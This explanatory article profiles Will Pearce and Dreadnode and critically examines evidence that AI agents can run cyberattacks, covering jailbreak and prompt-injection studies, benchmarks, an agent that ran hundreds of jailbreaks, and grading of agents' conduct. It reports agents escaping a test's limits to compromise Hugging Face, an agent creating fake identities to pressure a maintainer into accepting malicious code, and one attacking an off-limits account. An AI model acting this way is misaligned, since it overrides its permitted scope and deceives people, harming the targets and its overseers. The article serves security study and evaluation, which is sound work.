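# Will Pearce on the growing ability of AI agents to carry out cyberattacks

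## Who is Will Pearce, and why did he expect AI to change hacking?

Will Pearce is a security researcher who worked on the AI red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA, then founded Dreadnode with Nick Landers, a former consulting colleague. Dreadnode builds and tests AI agents for offensive security, which means attacking computer systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. In these exercises, the red team attacks and the blue team defends. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step. Pearce and Landers expect such agents to carry out attacks from start to finish soon.

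Pearce grew up in rural Kentucky and Landers in a small town in Utah, they say in Decibel's *Dreadnode*, an interview the venture capital firm published when it invested in their company. They worked together at Silent Break Security, a Utah consultancy, where Pearce attacked clients' networks and taught courses on doing so. He then became red team lead for a machine learning group in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to InfoconDB's *Will Pearce*, a conference biography from those years, he attacked AI systems at Microsoft and its partners and built methods for assessing them. He later joined NVIDIA's AI Red Team. SANS's *Will Pearce*, a biography from a security training organisation, lists him as lead of the AI red teams at both companies, while NVIDIA's *Will Pearce* gives his title there as Senior Security Researcher. He also helped design a capture-the-flag competition, a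 hacking exercise in which players retrieve a hidden string, for the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference.

Pearce spent much of that career attacking AI systems, which is a different skill from attacking with AI. He and Landers call the two hacking "on" AI and hacking "with" AI. Someone who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its instructions is hacking on AI. An attacker who hacks with AI uses a model to do some of the work, and the target can be any website or company network. Going by the biography, Pearce's job at Microsoft was hacking on AI. At NVIDIA he did both, since NVIDIA also credits him with developing red team tools that used machine learning. The claim that AI agents can carry out cyberattacks is about hacking with AI, so a strong record of breaking AI models only partly supports it.

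### What Dreadnode sells, and to whom it answers

Pearce and Landers founded Dreadnode in 2023, according to OODA Loop's company profile, *Dreadnode*. Its first product, Crucible, is a site where people practise hacking AI systems. The company later added Spyglass, which attacks AI applications that a customer already runs to find their weaknesses, and Strikes, which is for hacking with AI. Customers use Strikes to train their agents on realistic attack scenarios and run evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model or agent can do.

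Dreadnode also supplies the software that lets a model carry out attacks. Such software, usually called a harness, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. According to Dreadnode's documentation, an agent can read and write files, run commands and search the web by default, and add-on bundles specialise it for testing websites, working in networks or looking for software flaws. Customers can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness, so the results of Dreadnode's tests always reflect both the model and the harness.

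Decibel led Dreadnode's $14 million funding round in early 2025. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* also lists In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, as an investor. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode for a reported $95 million. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, names Brad Palm as Dreadnode's chief executive, but OODA Loop gives that title to Pearce. Otto describes the product CrowdStrike is buying as a platform that runs more than 100 known attack methods against AI models and agents before a company uses them. This tests the security of AI systems and doesn't involve agents that break into networks.

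Dreadnode earns more if customers believe that AI agents are becoming dangerous attackers, because it sells such agents, tests for them, and ways to check AI systems against attack. The fullest account of how its founders came to that belief is an interview that their investor published to announce its investment. The belief may still be right, and people often start companies because they are convinced of something. But Dreadnode's interest in the belief is a reason to give more weight to experiments with published numbers than to statements of outlook. Pearce made one such statement when he announced the funding: AI had shown what it could do in other fields, so "why should offensive security be different?" This is an argument by analogy, and whether it holds depends on what hacking consists of.

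### The stages of an attack, and what an agent adds

Pearce, Landers and Fulda (2020) divide an attack into five stages in *Machine Learning for Offensive Security*. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers email addresses and maps the systems that the target exposes to the internet. The second is initial access. The attacker either finds a software flaw and uses an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to make the system do something it should not, or deceives an employee with an email. Third, the attacker secures this foothold so that access survives a computer restart. The fourth stage is privilege escalation, which means gaining the rights of a more powerful user, such as an administrator. Finally, the attacker moves through the network to the machines that matter and copies data or does whatever else the attack was for. Many organisations manage their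 users and computers with Microsoft's Active Directory, so exercises in these later stages often use it.

Defenders may have a product monitoring every stage, as the paper points out, and this makes a whole attack much harder than any single stage. Suppose an attacker has a four in five chance of succeeding at each stage and can't retry. The chance of getting through all five stages is then about one in three. Real attackers can try again, but each failure gives defenders a chance to notice them. An AI model that is good at finding flaws is therefore some way from being able to carry out an attack.

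People have automated pieces of this work for decades with scripts, which are fixed lists of commands. A script is fast and cheap, but it works only as long as the network looks the way its author expected. *Towards Automated Intelligent Operations with Machine Learning*, the abstract of a 2020 talk at the TROOPERS conference, describes a human operator as taking in new information and putting out a command. It says this sounds easy to automate, but the automation of the day relied on "brittle logic" that was nothing like how a person decides. A chatbot can suggest something sensible in a situation that nobody foresaw, but a person has to type the command, see what happens and report back. An agent can choose a command and run it too. If a machine does not respond as expected, the agent reads the error and tries something else, with nobody at the keyboard. This makes an agent less predictable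 than a script, since it can also choose badly, and may do so many times in a row.

### Small experiments

Pearce's first post about machine learning for attackers, NetSPI's *Machine Learning for Red Teams, Part 1*, appeared on 14 November 2018, before language models of this sort existed. He complained that security companies used machine learning on data from enormous numbers of computers to spot attacks, and learned from each attempt to evade them, while attackers still worked by hand. Attackers also made little use of the data they did collect. Pearce guessed that they used less than 3% of it, though he warned against taking the figure too seriously. He ended the post by predicting that machine learning "will no doubt change the face of offensive security".

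Pearce based that prediction on a modest experiment. Email security products open suspicious attachments in a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts can watch what a file does. An attacker wants to know whether a program is running in a sandbox or on an employee's computer. Pearce trained a small neural network to distinguish the two by the list of programs running on the machine, using 190 such lists as data.

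By 2020 the collection had grown to 384 lists, 60 of them from sandboxes, and Pearce and colleagues compared a neural network with a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The network was right 92.71% of the time and the tree 94.80%. Those figures make the models look better than they were. The tree's test set held 77 machines, only 10 of them sandboxes, so a program that answered "ordinary computer" every time would have scored 87%. The tree recognised seven of the ten sandboxes, and one more or one fewer would have changed the result considerably. Pearce and colleagues stressed that missing a sandbox is the more serious mistake and called the tree's score on sandboxes "lower than acceptable", although their introduction described both models as "accurate enough to trust" with automated decisions.

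Pearce and Landers (2019) also covered other projects besides sandboxes in *Scheming with Machines*, a talk at a Las Vegas security conference that August. One was a system that recommended an operator's next command based on commands from earlier operations. In another, they used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach a program to move across a network. The first would help a human attacker and the second would replace one, and both are recognisable as early forms of what Dreadnode later built. The abstract gives no results for either project.

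Pearce and Landers made their name by attacking a machine learning system. Proofpoint, an email security company, sold a filter that scored incoming messages and blocked those that scored badly. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code behind the attack, which they presented at the DerbyCon conference that year and which became known as Proof Pudding. They obtained sets of messages with the filter's scores and trained a copycat model on them. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they learned from the copy what the filter scored well and could then write malicious emails that the real product let through. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

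In the interview with Decibel, Pearce and Landers say that Proof Pudding "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked", and they call it one of the first tangible cases of such an attack beating a widely used defensive product. The catalogue entry confirms that the flaw was real, but the claim that it was one of the first cases is their own estimate. Proof Pudding is weak evidence for the later claims about agents because, although a model helped the attackers, people planned the attack, built the copy and decided how to use what they learned from it.

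### The "so what" moment

The two told Decibel that the smaller experiments in command prediction, sandbox detection and path-finding were "all cool" but lacked a "so what" moment. That moment came with GPT-1 and GPT-2, the first two models in the OpenAI series that later led to ChatGPT. Once those models were out, they say, it was "immediately obvious" where AI would take offensive security.

GPT-1 and GPT-2 probably interested Pearce and Landers because the models learned to predict the next word of a text, and the two men had been trying to predict an operator's next command. They may also have seen a way around the shortage of data that had held back the small experiments, though they do not spell out either reason in the interview. Pearce and colleagues wrote that uses of machine learning in attack were hard to find, mainly because attackers had little data and could not share what they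 had. Each task needed its own model and its own hand-labelled examples, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of general text and can attempt many tasks. GPT-2 could not have broken into anything, but Pearce and Landers say they saw a trajectory from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The dates don't fit this story well. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, five months before Pearce's first post on sandboxes, and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, six months before the Las Vegas talk. So most of the experiments that supposedly came before the revelation came after it. The plans for future work in the July 2020 paper were still to gather more sandbox data, better balanced, and to classify lists of programs as text. They didn't include models that write text or choose commands. The word "immediately" probably reflects hindsight, in an interview given some six years after GPT-1, though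 publications do lag behind people's thinking, and the two may well have been excited by GPT-2 while finishing older work.

In his 2018 post, Pearce was already certain that machine learning would transform his trade, so his expectation of a large change did not depend on GPT. He was thinking then of malware with small neural networks inside it, and of assistance for human operators. He seems to have changed his mind later about which kind of AI would bring about the change and how much of the operator's work it would take over.

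Computing power also influenced them. They recall that NVIDIA told them to "solve the hardest problem we could think of with seemingly unlimited compute", and that "suddenly what seemed impossible was now possible". They had been training classifiers on a few hundred examples, so this must have been a large increase in scale. They do not name the problem they chose or report the results, so this part of the story rests on their word.

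## What do Pearce and Dreadnode say agents can do, and how has that changed?

### The forecast of early 2025

Decibel's interviewer told Pearce and Landers that automating attacks sounds dangerous. They replied that it "won't be long" before AI agents could run an attack from end to end, "all at machine speed". In their example, an agent plans a campaign, builds a fake website to collect passwords, sends thousands of emails, takes over accounts and then gains the access rights of more powerful users. The interview is undated, but it accompanied an investment that StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Dreadnode raising $14M in February 2025* (2025) dates to 1 February 2025. That was a Saturday, so the exact day may be a placeholder.

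The forecast is vague, since "won't be long" could mean one year or five. The example also doesn't cover a whole attack, because the agent never moves through the network or takes what it was sent to get. A fair test would be whether an agent can get through several stages of an attack against real defences, faster than a person could and with nobody choosing its steps. Pearce and Landers were not claiming to have such an agent at the time, but they told Decibel that they ultimately wanted to offer customers "fully autonomous operations".

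Pearce also appeared on two podcasts in 2025, and neither host's summary repeats the forecast. The first episode came out on 17 April, according to Audible's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security* (2025). CyberScoop's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security* lists the episode's topics as how testing AI models differs from testing ordinary software, the ethics of such testing, and regulation. These mostly concern hacking AI systems rather than using AI to hack. Craig's summary of the second episode, *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, describes Pearce treating attacks with AI as a natural extension of red teaming. It also discusses how more "eyes", even artificial ones, find more vulnerabilities. His colleague Brad Palm compared the arrival of AI to the leap from muskets to machine guns.

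The point about eyes is much more modest than the forecast. It could be true even if no agent ever completed an attack, as long as models can read a lot of code and their findings are right often enough to be worth checking.

### People with programs against chatbots

Dreadnode's studies of April 2025, June 2025 and May 2026 all measured attacks on AI systems, and no agent in them broke into an ordinary company network. This matters for the forecast because an agent can keep retrying against a chatbot in an exercise, but a company may notice after a few attempts and lock the attacker out.

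Pearce co-authored the April study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the player tries to prompt a language model into revealing a secret. People solved the challenge 69.5% of the time when they used automation and 47.6% of the time when they worked by hand. These figures count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

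The study counts any program that sends messages in bulk as automation, so it isn't specifically about AI agents. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the programs. The researchers inferred from behaviour whether people had used one, rather than asking them. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases they used a statistical classifier and then language models as judges. The definition of automation therefore partly depends on persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and somebody who stopped after eight failed attempts counts as a manual failure. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and 470 almost always. Attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the number of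 attempts alone could produce a bigger gap than the one in the data.

Differences between the challenges explain less. Mulla and colleagues point out that people rarely bother to write a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so automation was used disproportionately on hard ones, which should lower the overall automated success rate. Within individual challenges, automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. Some of these comparisons involve very few people, though. On one challenge the rates were 75% with automation and 8% without, but only about four people had automated it.

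Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot, and cares enough to do it, is probably already a better and more determined attacker. The researchers would have had to assign people to one method or the other at random to separate the program's contribution from that of the person who wrote it. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a program will keep going where most people stop. In one session, a program failed 613 times before it succeeded. The study offers less support for "machine speed", because the median successful solve took 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, although the easy challenges that people solved by hand account for some of that difference.

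### Agents on the same platform

Two months later Dreadnode published *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents working alone by giving twelve language models 70 challenges from Crucible. Landers was an author, but Pearce was not. A fairly plain harness gave each model the description and starter code that a human player gets, an environment for writing and running Python, and a way to submit the flag. A run ended when the model found the flag or reached 100 steps, and the model could not give up early. Most models had ten runs at every challenge. The table gives results for eight of the twelve.

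| Model | Challenges solved at least once, of 70 | Share of all runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (61%) | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 (56%) | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 (49%) | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 (41%) | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 (34%) | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 (31%) | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 (10%) | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% |

The two columns differ because a challenge counts as solved after a single success in ten runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, succeeded in about 328 of its 700 runs. All those successes came from the 43 challenges it solved at least once, where about three in four runs succeeded. Its success rate varied widely among those challenges. For example, it solved one challenge in eight runs of ten and another in only one. GPT-4.5 solved fewer challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though a larger share of its runs succeeded.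 It also averaged only about five runs per challenge, because OpenAI withdrew the model partway through, so it had fewer chances to solve each one.

An attacker who can keep retrying cares whether the agent ever succeeds. In a monitored network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm, so the share of runs that succeed is a better guide.

AIRTBench gives some evidence of how quickly models were improving. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22 challenges and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 39 in the same harness, so most of the gain presumably came from the model. Claude succeeded in 65.1% of runs on easy challenges but only 14.0% on hard ones. It succeeded in 62% of runs on prompt injection (writing text that makes a model disregard its instructions) but only 26% on "system exploitation", probably the category closest to ordinary hacking.

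Averaged across the models, a successful run took 19 messages and a failed one took 186. The agents generally solved a challenge quickly or not at all, whereas an attack on a network requires many correct steps in a row. These mid-2025 results gave little evidence that an agent could work well over a long run.

Dawson and colleagues also report that agents solved hard challenges over 5,000 times faster than people. I would not take that figure literally.

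The comparison is unfair to the people. Their average time on one challenge was 2,440 hours, or more than three months, but nobody spent that long working on it. The April study measured time from a person's first attempt to the successful one, including nights, weekends and any weeks away, and these times seem to be measured the same way. The median person who solved a challenge in that study spent 22 minutes on it. Agents that finished in a minute or two were still faster, but not close to thousands of times faster.

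Dawson and colleagues also conclude that leading commercial models far outperform open ones, citing Llama 4 Scout, which solved seven challenges. But DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (anyone can download it and run it without its maker's supervision), solved 29, more than GPT-4o did.

### One operator, 674 attacks

By May 2026 Dreadnode was describing an agent that could run most of a security test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a system in which a person describes what they want to test in ordinary language. The agent then picks the attacks, runs them, grades the results and compiles the findings. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Scout, the Meta model that had done badly as an attacker in AIRTBench. They gave the agent 68 goals, each something a safe model should refuse or avoid, such as writing ransomware or a discriminatory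 job advertisement.

The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, or about one attack every 16 seconds. The operator wrote no code.

The reported success rate of 85% appears to count 152 refusals as low-severity successes. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, in which the model dropped its safety rules and complied. Another 20 got partial compliance, and the model refused the remaining 253. The 85% matches the number of "findings", 573, divided by the number of attacks. But full and partial successes add up to only 421, which leaves 152 findings, exactly the number graded as low in severity. Without those, the success rate would be about 62%.

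The same language model that wrote the attacks also did the grading. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that language models can overestimate severity when used as judges, and their system lets a person overrule them. Many of the harmful requests also worked on the target without any disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a well-defended model.

The paper's title describes cutting the work "from weeks to hours", but the authors did not time human experts on the same job, and they say a full assessment would take days. They also stress that people still decide what to test and what the findings mean. Even so, the agent's share of the work had grown considerably. In the April 2025 study, people wrote the programs, and in AIRTBench, models wrote their own code to solve a puzzle set by someone else. In this paper, the agent planned and ran a campaign of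 hundreds of attacks from a description of the aims.

### Agents against real software

Most of the evidence about ordinary software and networks comes from outside Dreadnode. The most striking results on finding flaws came from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted its release because of what it could do, according to Airbus Protect (2026). According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

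This is good evidence for the claim about artificial eyes, since people had missed the OpenBSD bug for 27 years. But Schneier on Security calls what Anthropic released a "highlight reel" and notes that the public doesn't know how often Mythos flagged sound code as faulty. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 198 cases, which supports its findings on the flaws they reviewed but doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Even a good exploit also gets an attacker through only one stage of an attack.

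The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models on longer attacks. Airbus Protect took the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview as a sign that an old arms race was entering a more complex and expensive phase. IAPS, a policy institute, was more alarmed. Its analysis, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. At the new rate they would grow eightfold in a year, compared with not quite threefold at the old one. However, capability has no natural unit, so a doubling on one set of tests need not mean twice as many successful break-ins.

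Companies that test agents on their own networks don't necessarily let them act without supervision. When Sophos, a security vendor, ran one on an internal network in 2026, it included a step for human approval. Such a test can show that an agent finds real weaknesses, but not that it would have succeeded without human involvement.

### Attacks that really happened

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said in a talk that the company first saw malicious use of Claude in the spring of 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That November, nine months after the interview, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. People had chosen the targets and approved the important decisions, and the passwords Claude listed as obtained sometimes didn't work.

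The clearest cases of agents acting without such direction came in the summer of 2026, and they were accidents. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond the limits of a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alspach (2026) reports in *Huntress CEO* that Kyle Hanslovan, who runs the security company Huntress, said this was "very much not theory anymore". Hanslovan sells protection against such attacks, but others read the event the same way. TechRadar's opinion piece *When the attacker has no human left to catch* describes an intrusion into a major AI platform, apparently Hugging Face, as the work of an autonomous agent from start to finish.

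Anthropic made similar disclosures, and on 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

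The founders' forecast has held up reasonably well. About eighteen months after the interview, agents had broken into a real company without a person directing them, and one had tried to deceive people along the way. But Pearce and Landers had imagined somebody launching such an attack on purpose, and the testers had not intended these.

Reports of deliberate attacks followed in the autumn. *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, a blog post by the developer slabb, relays a Reuters report that attackers using AI agents had breached more than 100 companies for roughly $50 each. At the end of November, *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (Vakulov, 2026) described agents that combine several weaknesses, steal credentials and shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use. If the Reuters figures are right, price is no longer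 much of an obstacle. The figures are weaker evidence of reliability, which depends on how many other companies the agents tried and failed to breach.

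## Why does Dreadnode want these abilities measured, and can they be?

Measuring an agent's reliability requires testing it and counting the failures as well as the successes. Developers need a score to tell whether a change to the model or harness improved their agent, and without one buyers have little to go on but vendors' demonstrations. Governments have a harder problem because they have to judge the risk from a new model before there is any evidence from real attacks.

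Dreadnode has a business reason to argue for measuring these abilities, since it markets Strikes as "Custom Cyber Evals for AI Models and Agents". Its founders also cited a security reason, telling Decibel that the sooner people understand an exploit attackers are using, the sooner they can build ways to detect it.

### What Dreadnode asked the government for

Dreadnode's policy proposals come mostly from Daria Bahrami, its head of policy, rather than from Pearce. In March 2025 the company sent the White House recommendations for its AI Action Plan. Bahrami wrote on Bluesky that this was Dreadnode's first response to a federal request for information (velvethamm3r, 2025). The recommendations had two themes, "leveraging AI to protect America" and "attacking AI to find its limits". The second is a call for testing.

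The plan came out that July. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on federal evaluations of the most powerful models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation got the job of evaluating them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, and the government has since looked for companies to run open-weight models for these tests. This is close to what Dreadnode wanted, though that doesn't show that the company influenced it.

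On 1 August, Bahrami complained that adversaries were building AI attack capabilities "while we debate frameworks", and called for evaluation ecosystems, red teaming and procurement standards. Four days later, in *Spain’s Huawei Deal Is a Wake-Up Call for U.S. Federal Procurement Reform*, Bahrami (2025) explained the procurement standards. American agencies spend $774 billion a year on purchases, and she wants them to demand security that software can verify automatically. A 2025 executive order had started this with consumer devices, and she would extend it to AI systems. Open-source evaluation standards would set a minimum for low-risk uses, with stricter requirements for riskier ones.

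Automatic checks would also help small suppliers, which struggle to afford long manual audits. Bahrami discloses that Dreadnode could have a commercial stake in the debate. It would seem to benefit both as a small company and as a seller of evaluations.

Her proposal depends on people agreeing what a good test is. Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out when arguing for an earlier bill on AI testing that red teaming had no consistent standard, so exercises differed in aims, length and the access they gave testers. A program that checks whether a device has the right security settings is also much easier to write than one that checks whether an attacking agent behaved responsibly. In the same month as Bahrami's article, Pearce and four colleagues took up the problem of checking agents' behavior.

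### How an evaluation works

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an essay on evaluation design, describes cyber evaluations ranging from capture-the-flag exercises to stealing data from a network of 50 machines. They start with a sandboxed target, a vulnerable system that the agent can attack without harming anyone.

In *PentestJudge* (2025), Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, including Pearce, ran an AI agent on Game of Active Directory, a practice network for human testers. The network has five Windows machines with deliberate weaknesses. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, started from a separate computer next to the network. It had to become domain administrator, the user who controls the accounts and machines in one part of the network. It had a human tester's standard tools and made an average of 138 tool calls per run.

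At the end of a run, a short program often checks whether the agent succeeded by looking for a flag or inspecting the target. *Evaluations*, a page of Dreadnode's documentation, describes a platform that sets up a separate sandbox, runs the agent, applies the task's pass-or-fail rule and saves the full transcript with the score. A customer can then repeat the test, changing only the model.

The check can be wrong. In May 2026 Dreadnode fixed a bug in evaluations that combine a script or flag check with a language model's verdict. The bug had caused the platform to record failures when agents had succeeded.

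### Grading how the agent behaved

A company that hires human testers tells them which machines and accounts they may attack, and expects them not to crash anything. Sometimes it also wants them to imitate a particular kind of attacker, so getting in by some other method doesn't count. A flag check doesn't measure whether an agent meets these requirements. As Caldwell and colleagues point out, an agent might learn to pass tests by automatically trying every exploit it has, which no company could safely allow on a live network.

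PentestJudge uses a language model to grade the agent's conduct against a rubric. Human experts wrote the rubric as a tree, splitting each broad requirement, such as staying within the agreed limits, into narrower ones until each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent left a particular machine alone. Some questions cover results. Others cover operational security, which is roughly how quietly and carefully the agent worked, or tradecraft, which includes trying a second method when the first fails. The answers are weighted and combined into an overall grade.

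The judge gets one question at a time. Because the record of a run is too long for some models to read in one go, the judge has tools for searching the agent's commands and their output, and it can keep notes. It has access only to this record, so if the agent crashed a server and nothing in the output showed it, the judge could not detect the crash.

Caldwell and colleagues had thirteen models grade three runs and compared the models' grades with those of human experts. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed) with recall (the share of the experts' passes that the judge found). A perfect judge scores 1, and one that answered at random scored 0.49. The table shows scores for six of the thirteen models.

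| Judge | Overall F1 | Results | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost per run graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 | $0.13 |

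Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, giving the same answer as the experts 85% of the time. But the overall scores are misleading because questions about results dominated the rubric, and a simple program already comes closest to answering those. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.50 on operational security, one of the main reasons for having a judge at all. Caldwell and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can provide "reasonable verification" for 17 cents a run. But it scored 0.06 on operational security and 0.16 on tradecraft, so it looks like a poor choice for anyone who wants to know how an agent behaved.

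GPT-4.1 was the best judge of operational security, but it was judging attacks it had carried out itself, which may have helped its score. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.86 in that category, so OpenAI's models may just be good at these questions. Testing the judges on attacks by other companies' models would help show whether judging its own work gave GPT-4.1 an advantage.

One account was off limits, but the agent attacked it in some runs. Judges built on open-weight models often checked only a handful of the hundred or more commands, found no sign of the account and passed the agent. Stronger models searched the whole record for the account's name, though they sometimes failed the agent for breaking rules that weren't in the rubric. More exact wording fixed some of these errors, but a rubric rewritten in response to errors needs testing on new runs.

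A human expert costs about $94 per run by the researchers' figures, more than ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also suggest that checking a security test may take a less capable model than carrying one out, but three runs by one model on one network are weak evidence for that. Each judge graded every run five times and was mostly consistent, but this doesn't show how well it would grade runs on another network or by a stronger attacker.

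Caldwell and colleagues would eventually like to use the judge's verdicts to train agents that respect their limits. Training would reward whatever the judge passes, including behavior it passes by mistake.

### Memory and shortcuts

Game of Active Directory is public, and so are the solutions to many capture-the-flag challenges. A model trained on a solution might do well on the test without being able to break into anything new.

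Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four public collections. Depending on the collection, the agent had demonstrably exploited the target in only 62 to 87% of the cases where it obtained the flag. Counting only those successes lowered every model's score by 17 to 23% and changed the models' ranking.

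Memory explains little of this. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked it out in 115 of those cases and remembered it in nine. In other cases the flag appeared in the target's output, but the researchers could not identify an exploit.

However, a model can also correctly carry out a memorized solution, and the record would look like a genuine success. Fresh challenges are a better way to detect memorization. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a project in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of challenges and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. Some of that gap may exist because the live challenges were harder.

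Dreadnode's own version of the practice network, *DreadGOAD*, solves part of the problem. It can generate copies of the network with new names but the same attack routes. A model can't get into these copies by repeating a user name from a published walkthrough, but it can still benefit from knowing which weaknesses the network contains and in what order to use them.

### Budgets and refusals

A solve rate also depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) used the same harness to run models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a widely used set. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and in 86.4% with a limit of $2.10.

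Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76.2% of attempts under the higher limit, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate under the lower one. But solve rates don't reflect cost or tool use. Each success cost $3.18 with Claude and $1.03 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek also made about 96 tool calls per attempt, compared with Claude's 24, so it might be easier to detect.

Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the same test because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute Claude Fable 5's zero to the model's safety filters. A government that took it for a lack of ability would be making a serious mistake, because a user might find a way around the refusals, or the maker might relax them for approved customers.

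Dreadnode saves transcripts, which helps with several of these problems because a customer can check what the agent did and whether it refused. But someone still has to read the transcripts, or trust a model to read them, and a headline score is much easier to share.

### Five attempts at 30%

If its attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in only 30% of them has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

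Attempts often aren't independent. The 30% might be an average over ten networks, where the agent can always break into three and never into the other seven. In that case, five attempts at the same network are no better than one. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been equally likely to succeed on every AIRTBench run, at 46.9%, ten tries at each challenge would have solved practically all 70, rather than 43.

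Defenders can also change the odds between attempts. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm that shuts the attacker out for good. The 30% agent's chance of getting in within five attempts then drops from 83% to 46%. An agent that learns from its failures would do better than these figures.

Attackers can live with a low success rate if attempts are cheap, because they can move on to another company and one success may cover the cost of all the failures. A company's defenders have to stop every attempt, so a 30% success rate is alarming for them. But the same rate is disappointing if they want to use the agent to look for weaknesses in their own network. They learn little from a single failed run, since an agent capable of getting in would still fail seven times out of ten. Even with five runs, they would have about a one in six chance of missing a weakness that the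 agent can exploit, and a higher chance if it keeps failing for the same reason.

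## Does building AI attackers help defenders more than criminals?

Although an unreliable attack agent suits criminals better than defenders, Pearce and Landers justify building such agents mainly by what they do for defenders. The argument they gave Decibel rests on three premises:

1. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology can do good or harm.
2. If well-meaning people don't explore how AI can attack computer systems, "someone else will", and "probably not with good intentions".
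3. Defenders learn from attacks they have seen or, in a phrase the two men credit to the security community, "offense drives defense".

They conclude that responsible teams should build AI attackers first and put them in the hands of people who want to do good.

Their example of dual use is the Win32 API, the functions programs use to interact with Windows. Both hospital software and ransomware rely on it. The comparison suits a general language model, which most people use for work unrelated to hacking. It suits an attack agent less well, because the agent is built to break into systems. Dual use also means only that both sides benefit, while the conclusion requires defenders to benefit more than criminals, or at least sooner.

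### Would someone else build it anyway?

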